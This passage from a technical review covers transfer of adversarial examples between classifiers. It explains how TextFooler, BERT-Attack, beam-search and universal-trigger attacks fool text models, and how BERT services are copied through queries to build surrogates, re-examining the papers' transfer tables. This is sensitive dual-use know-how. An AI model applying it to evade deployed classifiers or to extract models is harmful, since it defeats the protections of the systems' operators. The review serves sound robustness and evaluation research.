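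Liu and colleagues also distinguished attacks meant to produce any wrong label from attacks meant to produce a particular one, such as "bird" for a photograph of a broom. For the second kind, they reported the "matching rate", the share of perturbed images to which the target gives the chosen label. When they made these images against a single network, that network always gave the chosen label, but the matching rate on the other networks was between 0% and 4%. Attacking four networks at once, with somewhat larger perturbations, raised the rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%.

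An attack with a low matching rate can still cause many errors. The researchers sent images aimed at chosen labels to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier with its own label list. Of the images made against VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the true one, but only 2% received labels close to the chosen one. For images made against four networks, those figures rose to 76% and 18%. The researchers judged closeness by eye. The distinction between causing any error and causing the chosen one matters for topic classification and three-label inference, but not for two-label sentiment tasks, where only one wrong label exists.

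### Early explanations of transfer

The linear explanation did not predict how well attacks transferred between these larger networks. Liu and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of their five models and found them close to 90 degrees. Under the first-order formula of Demontis and colleagues, a transferred attack does a fraction cos θ of the damage of a direct attack, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients, so almost no damage should have transferred. But that formula holds for small changes, and the attacks that transferred well made large ones. Liu and colleagues also plotted the models' decision boundaries around one example image and found that they lay close together, even though the gradients pointed in different directions.

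In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how close two models' decision boundaries are. On MNIST, an image moved in an adversarial direction reached the surrogate's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from that point. Their attack moved images a distance of 5, far enough to cross both. Hardening the second network widened the gap to 0.63, still much too little to stop the attack. These distances fit the earlier result that enlarging a perturbation makes it transfer.

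They also counted how many perturbations, all at right angles to one another, fooled the surrogate. For an average image they found about 44, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. For convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the numbers were 15 and 2. Two models that are each vulnerable in many directions are likely to share some of them.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that two models can both be accurate and easy to attack without sharing their errors. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Then they altered two pixels in the center of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and tell the digits apart from the sign of the product, but a linear model can't use them at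 all. After retraining, a small perturbation could still fool each model, but neither model's perturbation worked on the other. High clean accuracy and successful direct attacks on both models are therefore not enough to infer transfer, which has to be measured by running the perturbed inputs through the target.

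## Word-substitution attacks bring transfer tests to text, 2018 to 2020

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, found that early attacks on text classifiers lost much of their effect on any model or dataset other than the one they were built for. Most later transfer tests appeared in papers about new attacks, as a single small table near the end. These tables report different quantities on differently chosen texts, even though they look alike.

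### What changes when the input is words

Szegedy and colleagues made their image perturbations transfer better by increasing their magnitude. A single word substitution, such as "film" to "movie", can't be scaled up this way, so an attacker who wants a larger perturbation has to replace more words or accept worse synonyms. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) that inserting "not" is one edit but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

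Instead of a distance limit, word-substitution attacks therefore use a list of synonyms to determine which swaps are possible and a similarity score, usually computed by another neural network, to determine which of those swaps are acceptable.

Models also differ in their tokenisers, which cut text into units from a fixed vocabulary. Many older classifiers use whole words, while BERT splits rare words into pieces. An unusual synonym may therefore be missing from an older classifier's vocabulary, even though BERT can represent it as several known pieces. Yuan and colleagues compared 63 models and found that the choice of tokeniser affected transfer more than the type of network did. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still give differing tokenisers as a reason why methods from image attacks don't carry over to text, and they describe transfer between text models as under-explored.

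### How TextFooler works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later papers routinely use as a baseline. It needs only the scores that a model gives to each label. First it deletes each word w in turn and measures how much the model relied on it:

importance of w = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

Here F_y is the model's score for the correct label y. If the deletion changes the model's prediction to another label z, TextFooler adds the rise in the score for z. It then works through the words from most to least important, skipping ones like "the" and "when".

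For each word, TextFooler looks up the 50 nearest synonyms in a set of word vectors and drops any whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.7 or whose part of speech differs. It tries each remaining synonym in the sentence and keeps those for which a second network scores the new sentence as similar enough to the original. If any of these synonyms changes the model's label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it uses the synonym that most lowers the model's score for the correct label and moves on to the next word.

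Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each of seven datasets and reported accuracy on those texts before and after. On single sentences from film reviews, direct attacks lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed. On full-length reviews from the film site IMDB, they lowered it from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed. On the same reviews, they lowered the accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, from 89.8% to 0.3%.

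Without the similarity limit, BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and the attack changed fewer words.

Jin and colleagues also ran something close to a random-change control. They used TextFooler's usual synonym selection but chose the words to replace at random, keeping the share of changed words the same.

| Texts | BERT, clean | Random words replaced | Important words replaced |
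|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

Most of the damage comes from knowing which words matter. But inference is much more fragile than the other two tasks. There, replacing random words cost BERT 30 points. (The control is harsher than truly random editing, since the attack still chose the synonyms to hurt BERT.)

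Two human judges per task labelled 100 perturbed film-review sentences and 100 perturbed SNLI pairs, mixed with the originals. Their labels for the perturbed and original versions agreed for 92% of the film-review sentences and 85% of the SNLI pairs. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency, though Jin and colleagues don't report how often judges would disagree about an unchanged text. But some of it arises because the perturbation changed the correct label. In one example from the paper, "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat.

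Changes like this inflate transfer rates, because a good surrogate and a good target should both change their answers.

### Stopping at the first wrong label

A direct attack loses nothing by stopping as soon as the label changes, because it has already succeeded and any further swap would only make the text less like the original. In a transfer test, stopping as soon as the surrogate's label changes makes the text less likely to fool the target model.

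Suppose a task has two labels and the surrogate's confidence in the correct one starts at 0.97. Three word swaps lower it to 0.81, 0.62 and then 0.47, at which point the surrogate is wrong and TextFooler stops. The same swaps lower the target's confidence from 0.95 to 0.88, 0.74 and 0.58, so the target is still right. A fourth swap might have fooled the target too, but TextFooler has already stopped. The surrogate typically gets the final text wrong by only a small margin, although the last swap sometimes carries the text well past the decision boundary because each swap changes a whole word. TextFooler makes a small margin more likely because it chooses the most similar of the successful synonyms rather than the most damaging one.

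The image results are consistent with this. Tramèr and colleagues found that a second network's boundary lay a short distance beyond the surrogate's, so an attack that stopped at the surrogate's boundary would often have failed to cross the second. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) varied how far attacks went past the surrogate's boundary. Its attacks on image-forensics detectors had to reach a set confidence in the wrong label or count as failures, and it measured transfer at each confidence level.

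Text attacks can do this too. Guo and colleagues minimized the loss

max(φ_y − max φ_k + κ, 0)

where φ_y is the model's raw score for the correct label, max φ_k is its highest score for any other label, and κ is a margin set in advance. The loss reaches zero only when a wrong label leads by κ.

Liu, Xu and colleagues built an attack that makes more changes than its limit allows, then restores the least useful ones until the text is back within the limit, whether or not the surrogates already misclassify it. Across four datasets, it succeeded against BERT on 58.8% to 99.1% of texts, compared with 12.7% to 37.4% for an attack that ran TextFooler on a group of surrogates. The gap suggests that attacks transfer better if they keep changing words after fooling the surrogates. But the newer attack also weights its surrogates differently and selects the candidates it expects to transfer best, which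 could also explain the gap. An evaluator could isolate the effect of extra swaps by running TextFooler twice on the same texts, once as designed and once with a fixed number of additional swaps. People would then need to check the labels again, because the additional swaps could change the meaning.

### TextFooler's transfer table

Jin and colleagues tested transfer by measuring two models' accuracy on the perturbed texts that had fooled a third. For IMDB, the three models were BERT, the LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short windows of words. For SNLI, they were BERT and two older inference models, InferSent and ESIM.

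The table of results gives the target's accuracy on the perturbed texts but not on their clean versions, though the paper's other figures put limits on the clean accuracy. The CNN classified 892 of 1,000 clean IMDB reviews correctly and none after the attack, so the attack succeeded on all 892. BERT classified 909 of the 1,000 clean reviews correctly. At least 801 of those must be among the 892, so BERT's clean accuracy on the 892 was between 89.8% and 100%. Its accuracy on the perturbed versions was 90.2%, so the drop was at most 9.8 points, and there may have been none. The last column below gives the same calculation for every pair, assuming that the transfer test used the same 1,000 texts as the main experiment.

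| Task | Surrogate | Target | Target's accuracy on perturbed texts | Possible drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | LSTM | 84.9% | 3.7 to 15.1 |
| IMDB | CNN | BERT | 90.2% | −0.4 to 9.8 |
| IMDB | LSTM | CNN | 74.9% | 13.0 to 24.8 |
| IMDB | LSTM | BERT | 87.9% | 1.9 to 12.1 |
| IMDB | BERT | CNN | 84.1% | 1.9 to 15.9 |
| IMDB | BERT | LSTM | 85.1% | 1.7 to 14.9 |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM | 62.7% | 20.6 to 37.3 |
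| SNLI | InferSent | BERT | 67.7% | 19.2 to 32.3 |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent | 49.4% | 31.3 to 50.6 |
| SNLI | ESIM | BERT | 59.3% | 27.7 to 40.7 |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent | 58.2% | 23.4 to 40.5 |
| SNLI | BERT | ESIM | 54.6% | 29.6 to 45.4 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that transfer is higher in inference than in classification. That holds even without the missing clean accuracies, since every SNLI drop is at least 19 points and five of the six IMDB drops are below 16. It is less clear that shared weaknesses are the reason, because the attacked SNLI sentences average only eight words and the attack changed about 18% of their words, compared with 3.5% to 6.1% in IMDB. Replacing random words also hurt BERT's performance a lot on SNLI, and the judges' labels were less stable there.

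They also concluded that texts made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best. This can be checked on the four targets in the table that received texts from both BERT and another surrogate. BERT's texts did more damage than the other surrogate's to ESIM, but less to the CNN and InferSent, and very slightly less to the LSTM.

### BERT-Attack and the beam-search attack

A fixed list of synonyms ignores the sentence around a word, so *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT, which was originally trained to fill in missing words, to propose replacements. The attack ranks words by how much the victim model's score for the correct label falls when they are masked. It then tries BERT's most likely words for each position and, like TextFooler, stops as soon as the victim model gives a wrong label. For a word that BERT's tokeniser splits, it tries combinations of pieces and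 keeps those that read most naturally. Skipping such words raised the victim model's accuracy after attack on Yelp reviews from 5.1% to 7.1%.

BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words, so it was somewhat stronger than TextFooler with smaller edits. Its transfer table also gives the target's accuracy, but it is easy to misread because the surrogates are in the columns and the targets are in the rows, the reverse of TextFooler's layout. The 0.71 in the BERT-base row and BERT-large column is BERT-base's accuracy on texts made against BERT-large, a bigger version of the same model. BERT-large's accuracy on texts made against BERT-base is 0.86.

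Li and colleagues don't state whether they tested the target model on every perturbed text or only on those that fooled the surrogate. Like Jin and colleagues, they found that attacks transferred more in inference tasks. On MNLI, a more varied inference dataset than SNLI, BERT-large's accuracy fell from 86.4% on clean text to 43% on text perturbed to fool BERT-base.

Their human evaluation makes some of these results hard to interpret. People labelled 90% of the original MNLI examples correctly but only 70% of the perturbed ones, a drop of 20 points. ESIM's accuracy fell by about 17 points, from 76.2% on clean MNLI text to 59–60% on texts made against the two BERT models. The judges saw only 100 examples of each kind, so the two drops can be treated as about equal, and ESIM's errors may come more from the texts than from any weakness it shares with BERT. On IMDB, the judges' accuracy fell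 by only six points.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, used beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at every step. TextFooler and BERT-Attack keep only the best swap. The new attack ranks versions by the gap between the model's probability for the correct label and for the most likely incorrect label, and it can insert and merge words as well as replace them. It also stops at the first success. Against BERT, it succeeded on 99.2% of Yelp reviews and 98.3% of MNLI examples.

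Liu, Yu and colleagues returned to TextFooler's layout for their transfer tests. Each model's accuracy on the texts made against it is exactly zero, which means they kept only successful attacks.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Target | Target's accuracy on perturbed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | BERT | LSTM | 52.5% |
| Yelp | LSTM | BERT | 56.7% |
| MNLI | BERT | ESIM | 65.1% |
| MNLI | ESIM | BERT | 72.6% |

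The paper reports higher transfer on Yelp, a classification task, than on MNLI, an inference task. It calls this consistent with Jin and colleagues, but they found higher transfer on inference tasks. Errors on clean text don't explain the reversal. BERT mislabels 4.1% of clean Yelp reviews and 15.7% of clean MNLI examples, so subtracting these errors would widen the gap. The datasets and the permitted edits both differ from those in the TextFooler experiment, and either difference could explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, transfer is not always higher on inference tasks than on classification tasks.

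These results also limit how much the stopping rule can explain. The beam-search attack stops just as early as TextFooler and usually changes fewer words, yet over 40% of its Yelp texts fooled the other model.

### One phrase for every text

A universal trigger is a phrase that an attacker puts in front of any text to make a classifier mislabel it. Early triggers were gibberish, so Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, used a text generator to find more natural ones, and barred words that express sentiment. Adding "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive film-review sentences from 89.00% to 26.95%. Another eight-word phrase lowered its accuracy on negative sentences from 82.57% to 8.55%.

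Triggers are well suited to a before-and-after comparison because the same phrase is added to every test text. Researchers don't have to choose which successful attacks to transfer to the target, and the target's ordinary test accuracy is its clean accuracy on the same texts. Song and colleagues reported the drop in accuracy directly.

| Surrogate | Target | Drop on positive texts | Drop on negative texts |
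|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.91 points | 51.19 points |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.26 points | 25.33 points |

The LSTM's triggers cut BERT's accuracy from 92.86% to about 79% on positive texts and from 91.15% to about 40% on negative ones. For each label, triggers look far more effective in one transfer direction than in the other, but the average drops over the two labels are nearly equal, at 32.6 and 33.3 points.

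The experiment had no random phrases as a control, so these drops include the effect of putting any odd phrase in front of a review. The figures may also be less precise than the number of test texts suggests. If each comes from one phrase, as the main results do, another phrase from the same search might transfer quite differently. Song and colleagues asked people whether the texts looked natural, and the answer was yes in 44% of judgments on their triggers and 83% of judgments on ordinary text. They did not ask whether the reviews still expressed the same sentiment.

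### Why the tables don't compare

Four of these attacks were evaluated by testing BERT on sentiment texts made to fool an LSTM, so their results should be comparable. The table below converts them all to BERT's error rate.

| Attack | Dataset | Published figure | BERT's error, perturbed | BERT's error, clean test set | Texts passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | IMDB | accuracy 87.9% | 12.1% | 9.1% | those that fooled the LSTM |
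| BERT-Attack | IMDB | accuracy 0.83 | 17% | 9.1% | not stated |
| Beam search | Yelp | accuracy 56.7% | 43.3% | 4.1% | those that fooled the LSTM |
| Trigger | Positive film-review sentences | drop 13.91 points | 21.1% | 7.1% | all |
| Trigger | Negative film-review sentences | drop 51.19 points | 60.0% | 8.9% | all |

The rows share a scale but aren't directly comparable, because the TextFooler and beam-search rows exclude every text on which the attack failed against the LSTM, while the trigger rows include such texts. The clean and perturbed errors come from the same texts only in the trigger rows. In the other rows, subtracting the clean error from the perturbed error gives a rough estimate of how much the attack increased the error.

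The 84.9% in TextFooler's table means that most attacks did not transfer, but in other papers a high number means that most did. Yuan and colleagues reported the target's error rate. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) swapped texts between a BERT classifier and a CNN and reported a success rate above 80%, so most of its attacks transferred.

Some protocols also give the attacker several tries. Guo and colleagues sampled perturbed versions of a text and tried each on the target until one worked or they reached a maximum. Liu, Xu and colleagues allowed ten tries per text. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. The real gain is smaller because versions of the same text tend to succeed or fail together, but a success rate based on ten tries still isn't comparable to one based on a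 single try.

### Before and after on the same 245 texts

*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* tests transfer on 245 perturbed texts and their originals from each of two datasets, hotel reviews and social media posts in dialect. Unlike most of these tables, it reports the target's accuracy on both versions, and it uses the difference as the transfer score. This is the right design for measuring the effect on the target. The paper presents it as new for text attacks, although Song and colleagues had already reported drops from a known clean accuracy.

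The published numbers have a problem, however. Here are four of the twelve results, with the number of texts that each percentage represents.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Target | Original texts | Perturbed texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | CNN | BERT | 75.51% (185) | 24.48% (60) | 51.03 |
| Hotel reviews | LSTM | CNN | 52.65% (129) | 47.34% (116) | 5.31 |
| Dialect posts | CNN | BERT | 89.38% (219) | 10.61% (26) | 78.77 |
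| Dialect posts | LSTM | CNN | 87.34% (214) | 12.65% (31) | 74.69 |

The two counts add up to 245 in every row and in the other eight results. Two separate measurements would not do that twelve times, so one column is apparently 245 minus the other. In that case, the difference is twice the first percentage minus 100 and adds no information.

The paper doesn't explain the pattern, and its meaning depends on what the first column measures. If that column is accuracy on the original texts, the study doesn't measure the attack's effect on the target. The column could also be the share of perturbed texts on which the target kept the original label. A high value would then mean that the target resisted the attack, which would reverse the study's main findings. BERT would be the model most resistant to transferred attacks instead of the most vulnerable, and models trained on dialect would be less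 vulnerable than those trained on standard Arabic instead of more.

Earlier results in English support the reading that BERT resists transferred attacks. The Arabic study describes its finding as similar to that of Jin and colleagues, but in their table BERT always had the higher accuracy when two targets received texts from the same surrogate. Yuan and colleagues also found that BERT and its relatives resisted transferred attacks better than older networks did. Counting how many of the 245 texts each target got right both before and after the attack, only before, only after, and never would settle which reading is correct.

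## Experiments on the choice of surrogate, 2019 to 2026

Researchers who published new attacks mostly used whichever classifiers they already had as surrogates. Other researchers deliberately varied the surrogate to learn what makes one model a good stand-in for another. They trained some surrogates on the target's outputs, much as Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on MetaMind's labels, and trained others on labeled data for the task without using the target at all.

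### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied BERT classifiers standing in for paid online services. Two classified reviews by sentiment (Yelp, and TP-US, a set of American reviews from Trustpilot), and two classified texts by topic (AG News, with four topics, and blog posts, with ten). To copy a target, the researchers sent it texts from another source, either Amazon reviews or news articles, and trained a fresh BERT on the probabilities it returned. They sent either as many texts as were in the target's training set or five times as many. At Google's prices, the smaller number would cost about $7 for the blog classifier and $520 for the Yelp one.

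They then attacked the copy. Their main attack uses the copy's gradients to find the words that matter most and puts typos in them. Each arrow in the table runs from the smaller number of queries to the larger.

| Dataset | Target, clean accuracy | Surrogate, clean accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.5% | 90.5% → 92.3% | 47.5% → 53.6% |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 94.1% → 95.0% | 35.5% → 43.3% |
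| Blog posts | 97.1% | 88.2% → 92.8% | 64.9% → 76.5% |
| TP-US | 85.5% | 85.3% → 85.8% | 48.6% → 47.3% |

Few papers on text attacks give this many of the basic measurements. Only the surrogate's own error on the perturbed texts is missing.

On three datasets, extra queries made the surrogate more accurate and improved transfer. On TP-US, the surrogate's accuracy rose by half a point while transfer fell by 1.3 points. With 2,767 test texts, a fall of that size could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a rise. He and colleagues also ran three other attacks against the surrogates: TextFooler, TextBugger and the misspelling attack of Gao and colleagues. With more queries, all three transferred better on the other datasets and very slightly worse on TP-US. The TP-US surrogate was within 0.2 points of the target's accuracy from the start, so it had little left to gain.

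Across datasets, the surrogate's accuracy does not predict transfer. The Yelp surrogate is the most accurate of the four but has the lowest transfer, probably because a few typos do more damage in some tasks than in others.

On AG News, He and colleagues also varied the design of both models. Across eight pairings, the surrogate's accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 91.0%, while transfer ranged from 27.7% to 59.3%. Some of that spread arose because some targets were more vulnerable than others, but much of it remained when the target was the same. Against a BERT-base target, a BERT-base surrogate with 90.5% accuracy reached 47.5% transfer, while a BERT-large surrogate with 90.7% accuracy reached only 37.2%. Against a BERT-large target, the BERT-large surrogate did better, reaching 59.3% compared with 42.7% for the BERT-base one. Using a surrogate with the target's design thus raised transfer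 by 10 to 17 points, a difference that was hard to predict from the surrogates' clean accuracies.

### Why agreement needs its own measurement

He et al. attribute the benefit of extra queries to the surrogate's higher fidelity to the target, but they measured the surrogate's accuracy. Agreement is a more direct measure of fidelity. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) compares it to the surrogate's accuracy when the target's labels are treated as correct. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) similarly distinguishes attackers who want a model as accurate as the target from those who want a faithful copy, often as a step toward another attack such as a search for adversarial examples.

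As in the worked example on 1,000 texts, the surrogate's accuracy aₛ and the target's accuracy aₜ only set limits on agreement:

aₛ + aₜ − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |aₛ − aₜ|

For AG News, agreement was somewhere between 85.0% and 96.0% with the smaller number of queries, and between 86.8% and 97.8% with the larger. Those ranges overlap so much that agreement could have fallen while accuracy rose. For TP-US, where both models make more errors, agreement was somewhere between about 71% and nearly 100%.

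Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, measured both quantities. They trained their surrogates on text unrelated to the task, using sentences from Wikipedia or strings of random words. The results below are for film-review sentences, where the target's accuracy was 93.1%, and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where it was 76.1%. The last column is calculated from the others. In a task with two labels, both models are wrong on (1 + agreement − aₛ − aₜ)/2 of the texts, and dividing that by the target's error rate gives the share of the target's errors that the surrogate repeats.

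| Task | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement | Target's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67,349 random strings | 90.1% | 92.8% | 70% |
| Film reviews | 67,349 from Wikipedia | 91.4% | 94.9% | 75% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 from Wikipedia | 66.8% | 72.5% | 62% |
| BoolQ | 9,427, target returns labels only | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 from Wikipedia | 72.7% | 84.7% | 75% |

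With 50 times as many queries on BoolQ, the copy's accuracy rose by 5.9 points and its agreement with the target by 12.2. The copy became much more faithful, partly by picking up the target's mistakes, but accuracy alone would show only a small improvement in a mediocre classifier. When the target returned only labels, accuracy and agreement moved in opposite directions, though by less than a point each.

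High agreement on an ordinary test set doesn't show that two models will respond alike to perturbed text, because an attack pushes text away from the ordinary. Krishna and colleagues also copied a model that answers questions by picking out words from a passage. On a word-overlap score, the copy agreed with the original at 86.6 on real questions but only 59.2 on nonsense questions like those it had trained on. Agreement was similar among five versions of the original that differed only in their random seed, at 90.4 on real questions and 53.0 on nonsense. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) addresses this by reporting agreement on both 10,000 test inputs and 4,000 random ones, and by measuring transfer separately.

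An accurate surrogate gives the attacker plenty of texts to work on. When the design and the data stay the same, attacks built on a more accurate copy often transfer better too. Agreement with the target is probably a better predictor of transfer than accuracy is, but these two text studies can't confirm it, since He and colleagues measured transfer without agreement and Krishna and colleagues measured agreement without transfer.

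### Hiding or blurring the target's answers

He and colleagues tested whether the owner of a model can spoil the copying by changing what it returns. The owner can return only the label, flatten the probabilities so that they look less certain, or add random noise to them. All of these tests used the smaller number of queries. These are the results on AG News:

| What the target returns | Target, clean accuracy | Surrogate, clean accuracy | Transfer |
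|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Flattened probabilities | 94.5% | 90.9% | 53.3% |
| Label only | 94.5% | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Probabilities with noise, 0.05 | 94.3% | 90.1% | 40.3% |
| Probabilities with noise, 0.20 | 94.3% | 90.2% | 35.4% |
| Probabilities with noise, 0.50 | 76.4% | 89.0% | 20.0% |

The surrogate's accuracy hardly changes from top to bottom, while transfer varies by a factor of more than two. Training on exact probabilities presumably gives the surrogate information about how close each text is to the target's decision boundary, which an attacker can use but accuracy doesn't measure.

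He et al. concluded that a real defense has to sacrifice the target's accuracy, but their figures look somewhat better for the defender. Returning only labels lowered transfer by 8 to 15 points on all four datasets without reducing accuracy. Noise of 0.20 lowered transfer by 10 to 13 points on three of them and reduced accuracy by at most 1.7 points, but it did not lower transfer on TP-US. An attacker might recover some of the lost transfer with more queries.

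The strongest noise appears to work best, but its result is hard to interpret. The noisy target mislabels 23.6% of clean AG News texts, while its reported transfer is 20.0%, which taken literally means that the attack made the target more accurate. Transfer is also lower than clean error on TP-US (28.3% against 36.8%) and on blog posts (32.8% against 37.8%), but not on Yelp (16.6% against 12.2%).

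Noise should flip labels on perturbed texts about as often as on clean ones, so 20.0% is very unlikely to be the noisy target's error over all the perturbed texts. There are a few other possibilities:

- The researchers may have turned the noise off for the transfer test. The relevant clean error is then 5.5%, and the attack still did real damage.
- They may have counted the texts that fooled both models and divided by all the texts. This joint probability can easily be lower than the clean error.
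- They may have left out texts that the target got wrong when clean. But noise alone costs the target about 19% of its correct answers on AG News and 36% on blog posts, which would leave the attack with almost no effect.

He and colleagues describe transferability in one place as the misclassification rate of adversarial samples on the target and in another as the percentage of adversarial examples that transferred. Neither description gives the denominator, so the fall from 47.5% to 20.0% may reflect a worse surrogate, a change in what the figure counts, or both.

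The copy of the noisiest target was also far more accurate than the target itself, at 89.0% against 76.4%. He and colleagues found this surprising, but the noise probably averaged out over 112,000 queries. Noise also limits how often a surrogate can agree with its target. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* studies targets whose outputs are partly random, and estimates the highest agreement any surrogate could reach from how often the target repeats its output for the same input. If the AG News target keeps 81% of its correct outputs under noise (76.4/94.5), even a perfect copy of the underlying model would agree with it only about four times in five.

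### Sixty-three surrogates with no access to the target

Yuan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of independently trained text classifiers. Sixty of their 63 models were CNNs, LSTMs and BiLSTMs (LSTMs that read a text in both directions), with one to six layers. These models took whole words, characters or both as input. The word models started with either random word embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside a network) or one of three ready-made sets. The other three models were BERT and two close relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

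All 63 models were trained on the same two datasets, AG News and film-review sentences. Yuan and colleagues attacked each model with PWWS, a greedy search like TextFooler, and with GA, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of edited texts and combines them. Both methods could replace a word only with a WordNet synonym of the same part of speech. The transfer tests used 500 successful adversarial texts from each surrogate.

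To isolate one factor, they held the others fixed. For example, they measured the effect of architecture for a two-layer LSTM with random word embeddings by attacking a two-layer BiLSTM and a two-layer CNN that used the same kind of input. They then compared each transfer rate with the target's base transfer rate, which is the rate between two copies of the target. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, and a larger gap means that a mismatch in that factor matters more.

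| Factor that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (layers) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the sizes of the drops differ greatly. With GA, no mismatch causes a drop of five points or more, and the drops for architecture, embedding and capacity are within half a point of one another on AG News. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues ran GA without its usual language-model filter, which removes about 65% of the candidate substitutes. With many more words to choose from, GA may have made larger changes that fool most models regardless of their design.

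The effect of tokenisation is also hard to separate from that of pretraining. The models that take in both words and characters use ELMo, a set of embeddings learned from a large body of other text, and BERT, which uses word pieces, is also pretrained. The cleanest comparison is between word and character models. On AG News with PWWS, adversarial examples made against character models fooled other character models 38.6% of the time, but fooled word models only 23% to 26% of the time. Examples made against word models fooled character models about 22% of the time. The low transfer between the two types makes sense, since a synonym that a word model treats as an unrelated symbol may share most of its letters with the original.

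### Asymmetry between LSTMs and BERT

Yuan and colleagues also averaged the transfer rates by family, with RoBERTa and ALBERT counted as BERT. These are the rates on AG News with PWWS:

| Surrogate | Target: LSTM | Target: BiLSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
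| BERT | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Texts made against LSTMs fool BERT models 19.0% of the time, while texts made against BERT models fool LSTMs 35.7% of the time. BERT models are harder to fool, but this explains only part of the difference, because texts made against one BERT model fool another 39.6% of the time, not much less than the 44.8% among LSTMs. Using a surrogate from the other family instead of the target's own lowers the rate by 20.6 points for BERT targets but only 9.1 points for LSTM targets.

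Yuan and colleagues write that adversarial texts made with BERT transfer slightly worse than those made with other models. In this table, though, they fool each older family about as often as texts from the other two older families do. BERT looks like a reasonable choice for an evaluator who can build only one surrogate and doesn't know the target's design.

The researchers suggest that BERT relies on more words, so changing a few of them has less effect. They illustrate this with a single headline, which isn't enough to establish the explanation. The headline begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings". Most of the older models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", and most were sensitive to replacing "Storage" with "depot". That change barely affected BERT and its relatives.

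### What the base transfer rate leaves in

Subtracting the base rate is meant to remove effects unrelated to the surrogate. One such effect is the target's ordinary mistakes, which raw transfer rates count as successes. These would cancel out only if the target made equally many mistakes on both sets of texts, which is unlikely because a transfer test includes only texts that the attacked model got right when they were clean. A twin of the target shares most of the target's mistakes, so few texts that the target gets wrong remain in the test, while more remain when the surrogate is unrelated.

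Suppose the target mislabels 3% of the clean texts used with its twin and 9% of those used with an unrelated surrogate, and these texts stay mislabeled after the attack. Suppose also the perturbations turn 50% of the target's correct answers into wrong ones with the twin and 40% with the unrelated surrogate.

Base transfer rate = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.50 = 51.5%

Transfer rate from the unrelated surrogate = 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.40 = 45.4%

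The subtraction gives a gap of 6.1 points, although the conditional transfer rates differ by 10. If the perturbations had no effect on the target, the rates would be 3% for the twin and 9% for the unrelated surrogate, which would make the unrelated surrogate appear six points better. So the base rate corrects for the target's vulnerability, but only partly for its clean errors. Using conditional transfer rates for both would solve the problem.

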